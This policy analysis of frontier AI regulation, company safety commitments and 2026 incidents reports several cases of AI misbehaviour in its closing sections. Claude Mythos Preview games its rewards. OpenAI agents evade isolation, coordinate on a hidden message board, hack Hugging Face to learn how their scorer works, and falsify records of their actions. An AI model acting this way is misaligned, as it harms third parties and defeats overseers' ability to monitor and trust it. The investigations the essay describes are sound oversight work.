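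The Hugging Face investigation is probably the best evidence that access should be a legal right. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. Evaluators who need a developer's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism, even if they are honest.

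### The bill to ban superintelligence

Some supporters of regulation think even a compulsory version of Amodei's plan would be too weak. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by saying "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a bill in September to do this.

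*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process. The agency would monitor frontier models from training onward and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

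Under the official summary's definition, a system counts as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. It also counts if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The second criterion describes what the sponsors fear, but the first is much broader, and a court might well decide that some existing models meet it. The new agency would then have to supervise the destruction of those models, which seems to go far beyond preventing the development of more dangerous ones.

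The temporary pause has a clearer purpose. It would give the agency time to develop tests and assessors for frontier models, both of which are still immature, before it had to judge a dangerous model. Under Amodei's plan, the regulator would learn while the companies kept developing models.

Sanders's office argued that AI companies had promised to stop if their technology became unsafe but that none had taken "meaningful steps" to back up that promise. This criticism is a bit unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training that summer, though only for weeks. Some of the companies' own staff share the sponsors' worry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). So did Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the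 most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful systems might eventually resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need to be more aggressive. He and the bill's supporters therefore disagree partly about timing.

### Asking the courts to stop development

On November 12, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. The complaint quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance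 industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The nonprofits say the companies have already harmed them by forcing them to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

This seems unlikely to work. The judge would have to use a general business law to halt most of an industry that Congress has chosen not to regulate. The order would also be hard to apply, since the companies can't agree on how to measure capability. It would freeze each of the five companies at its own level, so the leader would stay ahead of the other four, while companies outside the case could catch up.

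States have mostly targeted OpenAI. Florida sued it in June over ChatGPT's effects on children and information the chatbot allegedly gave school shooters. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the judge has not yet ruled, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it would work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI's point is fair if one company's pause lets another take the lead, but it doesn't justify leaving OpenAI unsupervised.

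Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Nobody currently knows how to prove that a model is aligned, so the order, read strictly, would amount to a ban.

California's own suit followed in November and focuses on loss of control. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed OpenAI losing control of its models, and he blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the state proves even a good part of this, it will be much harder to argue that companies can police themselves.

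### Who writes the rules, and who checks the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that regulating companies with many lawyers lets those companies write the rules and keep everyone else out. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from this criticism.

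Amodei's plan would spare small companies, so an ordinary start-up would have little to fear. But a start-up trying to reach the frontier would face costs that Anthropic and OpenAI can easily afford. The worry about incumbents writing the rules also applies to the existing system, in which companies write the frameworks that the law then holds them to. A regulator with its own standards would give these companies less control over the rules, unless it simply copied theirs.

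Amodei's June essay already addresses the complaint about officials. It proposes limiting the power to block models to a few specific risks and protecting companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These protections matter because an official who can stop a training run can also threaten to stop one for political reasons. A regulator could also fail by never using its power. A legal deadline for reviewing test results and a duty to publish the reasons for each decision would make both failures easier to spot.

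### China

A law that slowed only American companies might help Chinese ones catch up. If each new model would double the speed of research, applying the 90-day wait to two generations would set an American developer back roughly 90 days in total, or about half of a six-month lead. This assumes that Chinese companies wouldn't wait and could continue at full speed without newer American models to learn from, which is doubtful. The developer would also lose less time if new models helped less with research.

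Amodei thinks the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and wants to protect it with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is even larger. Sanders and Casar also want export controls, along with international agreements to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

These two aims can conflict. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that China has expressed concern that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up. Tighter chip controls make that suspicion more reasonable. The controls may still be worth having if China would refuse any agreement, but they are a poor way to persuade it to join one.

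### Trump's opposition and the White House accord

Donald Trump has been the most immediate obstacle to federal legislation. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, he told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* observes that he seemed unaware of the word's technical meaning, since he was proposing "super intelligence" as a better-sounding name for AI in general. In June, his administration had set up only a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

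On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

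The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

They also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

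Under the accord, no outsider can stop a model, and the companies can decide how much an outside evaluator gets to see. The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to defend a weaker promise. When OpenAI announced its four assessors in November, it described them as part of its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's promise of employee-like access.

Trump has since expressed some openness to further guardrails, and Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms. Sanders and Casar had wanted their bill to be a top priority if Democrats won. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a law requiring testing and outside evaluators seems much more likely to pass in the next two years than a ban. Before the midterms, a bipartisan group of ten House members had urged their leaders to speed up the oversight bills pending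 in the House.

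## Whether written safety commitments held once they became costly

No American regulator can yet stop a training run, so the main written limits on frontier developers are the ones they set for themselves. A company can escape such a limit by breaking it, rewriting it before it applies, or wording it so loosely that it never applies. Breaches are the easiest to spot, but rewriting and loose wording are more common in the documents.

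Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of whether such commitments hold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy and that 11 others have since adopted something similar. Anthropic publishes each old version and a log of its changes, so anyone can compare what it promised with what it later decided.

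### The 2023 promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its models at the time needed only ASL-2 protections. A model would need ASL-3 protections if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. At each level, Anthropic had to have specified security measures in place before training a model, and further safeguards before anyone used it.

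Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet the matching safety level. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests would trigger early, leaving a margin of about sixfold in effective compute before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered them before the protections were ready, Anthropic would stop training. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

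Some of Anthropic's smaller promises matter for what came later. It promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, and to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. It also said in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing toward imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic would invoke it only after consulting governments.

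In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

### Changes before the promises came due

Anthropic broke some minor rules in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its review of the first year found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to establish the required sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. The second version, in October 2024, allowed six months between tests and dropped the fixed margin. These changes look like sensible corrections to rules that were more precise than the science supported.

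The second version also widened the exception for rivals. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic no longer needed an extreme emergency to invoke it. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and it would then press the US government to regulate. This exception, which was in a footnote, made nearly the whole policy conditional.

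The changes in 2025 came closer to when the promises would apply. On March 31, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. Less than two months later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. By then, Anthropic had described some of the capabilities that would require ASL-4 safeguards, but it had not worked out what those safeguards were.

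On May 14, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. After the change, Anthropic no longer had to show that its skilled employees couldn't steal the weights. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of theft barely changed the risk.

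That argument may well be right, but Anthropic settled what the standard required only about a week before it had to comply. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff disagreed about the standard. Some believed it covered technical employees with authorised access to the weights, a requirement he thinks was unrealistic to meet in the time available. On their reading, Anthropic would have had to delay the model or admit that it did not meet the standard.

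Something similar happened in February 2026. Anthropic's policy then required a written case that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to acceptable levels if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. However, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each stronger model, and it published the one for Opus 4.6, so it still did much of the work that the threshold would have required.

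### What version 3 replaced

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The more demanding safeguards are in the second group, including security strong enough to resist theft by most state-backed hackers. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

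Anthropic has dropped its general promise to pause, leaving an appendix on competitors that describes two situations in which it will delay development or deployment.

| | Versions 1 and 2 (2023–2025) | Version 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **When Anthropic must pause** | A model needs safeguards that aren't ready | Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, and either it is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are careful |
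| **What it must achieve before continuing** | The safeguards set for that level of capability | If ahead, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; if rivals are careful, protection at least as good as theirs |
| **If a rival is careless** | Anthropic may invoke an exception | The promise doesn't apply unless Anthropic is clearly ahead |
| **If the lead disappears during a pause** | The pause continues, unless an exception applies | A pause that depended on the lead can end |

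Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

The promise for a company in the lead is narrower than it looks. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and a rival three months behind might well have one soon. The promise also tends to expire as Anthropic keeps it. If rivals carry on at full speed, each month of a complete stop costs a month of lead, so:

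longest required pause = current lead − smallest lead that counts as significant

Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and considers a lead of less than three months insignificant. It would then have to pause for at most three months, even if the safety problem took a year to solve. Anthropic has not said how long a lead must be to count as significant.

Anthropic's promise about what it will do if its rivals are careful is also easy to escape, because a single careless company would cancel it. If four competitors each had an independent 70% chance of being able to show that their models are safe, all four would succeed only 24% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence that all of them had succeeded, but companies keep much of the relevant information private.

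That leaves out the case that Shlegeris and Greenblatt worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is reckless. Anthropic's third commitment is to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it says it won't necessarily delay anything for this.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason is that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead, which is also the reason Amodei gives for staying at the frontier. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

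Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that the thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was either low or high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it is hard to persuade them when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

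The higher levels also looked impossible for a company to meet alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that meeting its strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, thinks the old promise was making Anthropic worse at judging risk. Staff knew that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could force a long pause and badly damage the company, so he felt enormous pressure to find that the model was below the threshold. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he didn't want an honest assessment to do the company so much harm. Leaders thought their models could plausibly cross those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have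 the safeguards ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years.

He also found that the distant goals didn't motivate anyone. People worked urgently on ASL-3 because they could see how to reach it. For ASL-4, they could either gamble on projects that would probably fail or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline never came. He compares this to running, where trying to beat your own best time helps more than trying for the world record.

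Karnofsky says policies like this were never mainly meant to produce a voluntary pause. He helped METR develop the idea in 2023, and METR's original proposal included an escape clause for a company whose rivals would not slow down. He also does not think Anthropic should have waited until its own escape clause applied and then invoked it. He expects that hardly anyone would have been alarmed, and that other companies would have learned they could drop a promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

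His argument about incentives is strong, and it applies to any promise in which the company itself judges whether it must stop. But it doesn't justify dropping the promise, because the company could let someone else decide when a model has crossed the line, which is what Amodei now wants from a law.

### Whether this broke a promise

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed version 3 among reasons to doubt Anthropic, saying that it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei answered the list at length in October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he cited sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. But a company can choose to give up money for safety and still not be bound by its promises.

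Anthropic rewrote the promise but technically did not break it, because the policy always allowed revisions and Anthropic had not declared that any model had reached a level requiring safeguards it couldn't provide. Karnofsky is frustrated that people treat every loosening as dishonourable, and wants them to judge the changes on their merits.

He accepts, though, that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The impression was reasonable, because version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force until the rewrite, opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anyone who relied on that sentence, including an employee deciding where to work, had good reason to feel misled.

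Williams and Freund were fairly negative about version 3 at first but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for a company to be open about its limits than to retain a promise it won't follow. The alternatives were to pause and fall behind, or to retain the promise and use the exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little to the risk.

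They still see a drawback. Releasing a model in defiance of a pause commitment would have attracted a lot of attention, perhaps from regulators too. Admitting in a report that the risk is high, and explaining why the company is going ahead anyway, probably won't. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reporting that came with them. And they thought Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believed no company could solve the problem alone. Amodei's essays since June call for binding rules, which largely addresses that criticism.

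### What version 3 added, and the changes since

In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its view of the overall danger from its models and its reasons for continuing. The reports cover some models that only its staff use. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in how the company is governed, must both approve a report if the case for continuing depends heavily on how dangerous Anthropic's rivals are.

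Anthropic also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and grades itself on them. So far it has met several. By April 2026 it had launched some ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on data retention. In October, nearly three months early, it completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, a goal it had been only moderately confident of achieving (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*). Meeting goals early is a good sign, but Anthropic sets these goals itself and could have chosen ones it expected to meet.

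Anthropic had revised version 3 four times by July 2026. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other situations and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it already had that freedom and did not promise to use it. Later that month, it gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which is a real check. In July it stopped promising to show the full reports to all staff with regular security clearance. At least 200 employees would see them, and the rest would get a version with a few redactions.

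The most important revisions concern what makes a model "highly capable", because neither promise to delay applies until Anthropic has such a model. Under version 3.4 of the policy, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles its previous rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks set to accelerate further.

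Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding threshold. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods each normally improve models threefold in a year, or ninefold together. Doubling that rate means fitting two years' gains into one, which is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic also decided in July that the threshold would not be crossed if AI were only preventing a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, but AI kept it steady, this would not count, even though AI would have doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and steady progress may never accelerate. That is a reasonable definition of an explosion, but models could be doing a great deal of the company's research before the stronger promises apply.

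### OpenAI's promises

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building human-level AI first. The charter suggests a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to building AGI to trigger its promise to stop competing and help. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded partly over safety concerns, is about as plausible a candidate as any, yet the two companies still compete. OpenAI could say that Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, or that OpenAI is itself close to succeeding. The wording is so loose that nobody could prove OpenAI had broken the promise.

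The clearest breach involved OpenAI's July 2023 pledge to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured to that date, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got anything close to this and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI broke up the team the same month.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, since it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If that computing power later grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI failed to keep even this fairly modest promise, which is a bad sign for more demanding ones.

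In December 2023, OpenAI committed in the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, not to develop a model further if its risk was still "critical" after safeguards. In April 2025, it added that it might loosen its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

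OpenAI's exception is more transparent than Anthropic's old footnote, and harder to use quietly than Anthropic's new appendix because OpenAI has to announce when it uses it. It still lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI did not use the exception when it paused work on Astra in August 2026.

### Google DeepMind and the international pledges

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, allowed alternatives to a pause. If a model approached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold, or use other measures, such as more precise tests, to make sure the model didn't reach that capability without them. In February 2025 it added that many of its safeguards were recommendations for the whole industry, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Anthropic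 moved to much the same position a year later, so its rewrite did more to bring it closer to its rivals than to set a precedent.

All three companies were among the sixteen that had made a stronger promise at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. The sixteen agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. The promise made no exception for a company whose rivals were careless. But each company sets its own thresholds and nobody enforces them, so a company can keep the promise by choosing a threshold it won't reach.

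That promise is hard to reconcile with frameworks that make safeguards depend on what rivals do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which said it helped to satisfy the Seoul commitments, still contained the pause. A company that continues because its rivals are worse may be making a defensible choice, but it said in Seoul that it would stop.

Even the easier parts of the Seoul pledge caused disputes. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the model's safety information only weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its commitment to be open about testing, and Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. They disagreed partly about whether an "experimental" release counts as a release, which the pledge's loose wording leaves the company to decide.

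The White House accord of September 2026 continues the pattern, because each company can comply by its own standard. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

### Scoring companies against their pledges

Jennifer Wang and colleagues tried to check compliance systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They wrote a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from 2023 on, and used it to score 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

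A company that scored zero here may still protect its weights well without saying so, and some security details are better kept secret. The study measures whether outsiders can tell that a company kept its word, and for most companies they often couldn't. Most of these commitments were also easy to keep compared with stopping a training run. OpenAI scored high, but the eight commitments didn't include its promise on computing power, which it broke.

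Other ratings measure the quality of the promises themselves. In late 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and hardly any companies had specified what level of capability would make them pause development. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 safety index, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

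These ratings came out before version 3 and the incidents of 2026. Companies also score higher for putting commitments in writing, so a company could improve its score with a pause commitment that it later withdrew.

### How to tell whether a promise changed a decision

A company that keeps a promise may only be doing what it wanted to do anyway. Showing that the promise affected its decision would require evidence that the company had been heading toward a different choice, such as an abandoned launch date or a record of executives who argued to continue and were overruled. The case would be stronger if the company had written the promise well before the decision and had not changed it as the decision approached. Embedded evaluators could look for such evidence if they had access to the company's decision-making as well as its models.

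There is some evidence that written commitments led to modest safety measures. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for biological weapons without its published safety policy. The work needed help from teams across the company that were busy with other priorities, and its supporters could point to the policy. When staff later wanted to weaken a safeguard, people would object that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next report. Karnofsky has a stake in the matter and isn't sure the effort was worth it, but he describes a specific way the policy changed what people did. None of this required Anthropic to stop development, and the company says the costs were reasonable.

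There is much less evidence that commitments to drastic measures held. The best example is OpenAI's August 2026 pause, which matched a rule the company had already written. But the pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI might have paused even without a framework. Anthropic's delay to its next training run in November is even weaker evidence because, according to Scripps News, Amodei called it a proactive step and not a response to a particular safety or security risk.

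A better test of these commitments may be coming. Anthropic said in an updated filing for its stock market listing that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatically faster AI research, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. It admitted that it had not always noticed past accelerations right away and might miss the next one. It is also considering another update to the policy, meant to keep people in control of how it develops new models.

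Crossing the threshold would have milder consequences for Anthropic under version 3 than under the old policy, so if Karnofsky is right about incentives, the company should now find it easier to admit that it has crossed it. If it does so promptly, and then either delays its models or publishes clear evidence about its rivals to justify not delaying, the new commitments will have passed a test that the old ones never faced. If it changes the definition again just before a model would meet it, outsiders will have good reason to think that Anthropic changes the threshold whenever it would constrain the company.

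## What developers did in 2026 when their models proved dangerous

Before 2026, a developer worried about a model's safety usually just delayed its release. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years, according to Samaa TV. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training. Their actions that year are better evidence than their written policies of how much they will give up for safety, although most of what outsiders know about those actions comes from the companies themselves.

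### Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos

By February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws. Anthropic decided not to put it on general sale, and Amodei instead announced early access for "defenders" (gentic.news, *Anthropic Delays Mythos Preview, Offers Early Access to Defenders*). By August, ordinary customers could use Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against hacking, but Anthropic still limited Mythos itself to selected companies, including Apple (MacRumors, 2026).

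This was a delayed release on the scale of measures. Anthropic lost sales but could still use the model internally, for example to look for weaknesses in its test environments. The restriction partly failed. Hart, in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, cites a Bloomberg report that a small group of unauthorised users had been able to use Mythos since the day Anthropic announced the limited rollout.

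Anthropic took some less visible steps around the same time, which it described months later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards. It had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and was adding more and more disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of reinforcement learning and restarted from an earlier version of the model.

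In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks a model practises on and the rules for scoring them) for about a month. Staff had been creating environments faster than they could check them, and during the freeze they found problems in more than 10% of those in use. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features.

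The rollback set training back only very briefly, and the freeze applied to changes in the environments, so training could presumably continue. Moving so many engineers was probably the bigger sacrifice. To its credit, Anthropic did all this before its models had caused any public incident. But it didn't tell the public until August 31, so nobody outside the company could judge the measures while they were in force.

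### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of problems OpenAI had seen weeks earlier. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. It meant to keep many of the agents in this training apart from each other and off the internet, but by late May some had found ways around both restrictions. One internal team noticed, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant the agents' communication was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Security staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and OpenAI restarted its tests of how well the models could hack.

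The agents had a new message board by July 8, and by July 11 they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. It found out because the agents went on to attack its internal network, which set off a security alert on July 19. OpenAI linked the alert to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and announced its involvement on July 21.

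OpenAI didn't detect the attack until eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, although one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet in late May. A developer that intends to stop when it sees danger needs warnings to reach the people who can order a stop, and here the early warnings apparently didn't.

Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, then investigated how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack and divided up the work. One became a kind of manager, sending roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

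Many of these agents had been stuck on tasks impossible to do as intended. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but believed the automated scorer would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

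This was serious misalignment, but it doesn't look like scheming. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some small-scale falsification. The agents seem to have done this to pass the test, not to hide aims they meant to act on later. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood also described the behaviour as seeking a high score.

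The investigation had important limits besides the six days the team spent at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's planned fixes were also out of scope. The company could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

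So the investigation is good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI's response was adequate. METR has since called for fuller investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes would reliably prevent it. The Decoder reports that METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

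### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI says its response began on July 19, when it began stopping the hacking tests. The next day, it shut down a service that its training depended on, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. OpenAI restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what could restart.

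On August 7, OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model that had not been involved in the attack. It slowed Astra's development and voluntarily told the White House (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On August 18, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

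OpenAI both paused training and restricted internal use, two of the more expensive measures. But it said it hadn't paused all research, training or customer products, and smaller training runs continued. Some of Astra's own training met the new security standard and could also continue. OpenAI said the work had caused great cost and delay, but gave no figures.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. In the same article, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom called the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. If Freedman is right, worried staff can influence a company partly because they can leave, and the ten people in Shlegeris's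 scenario might have a little more power than Shlegeris assumes.

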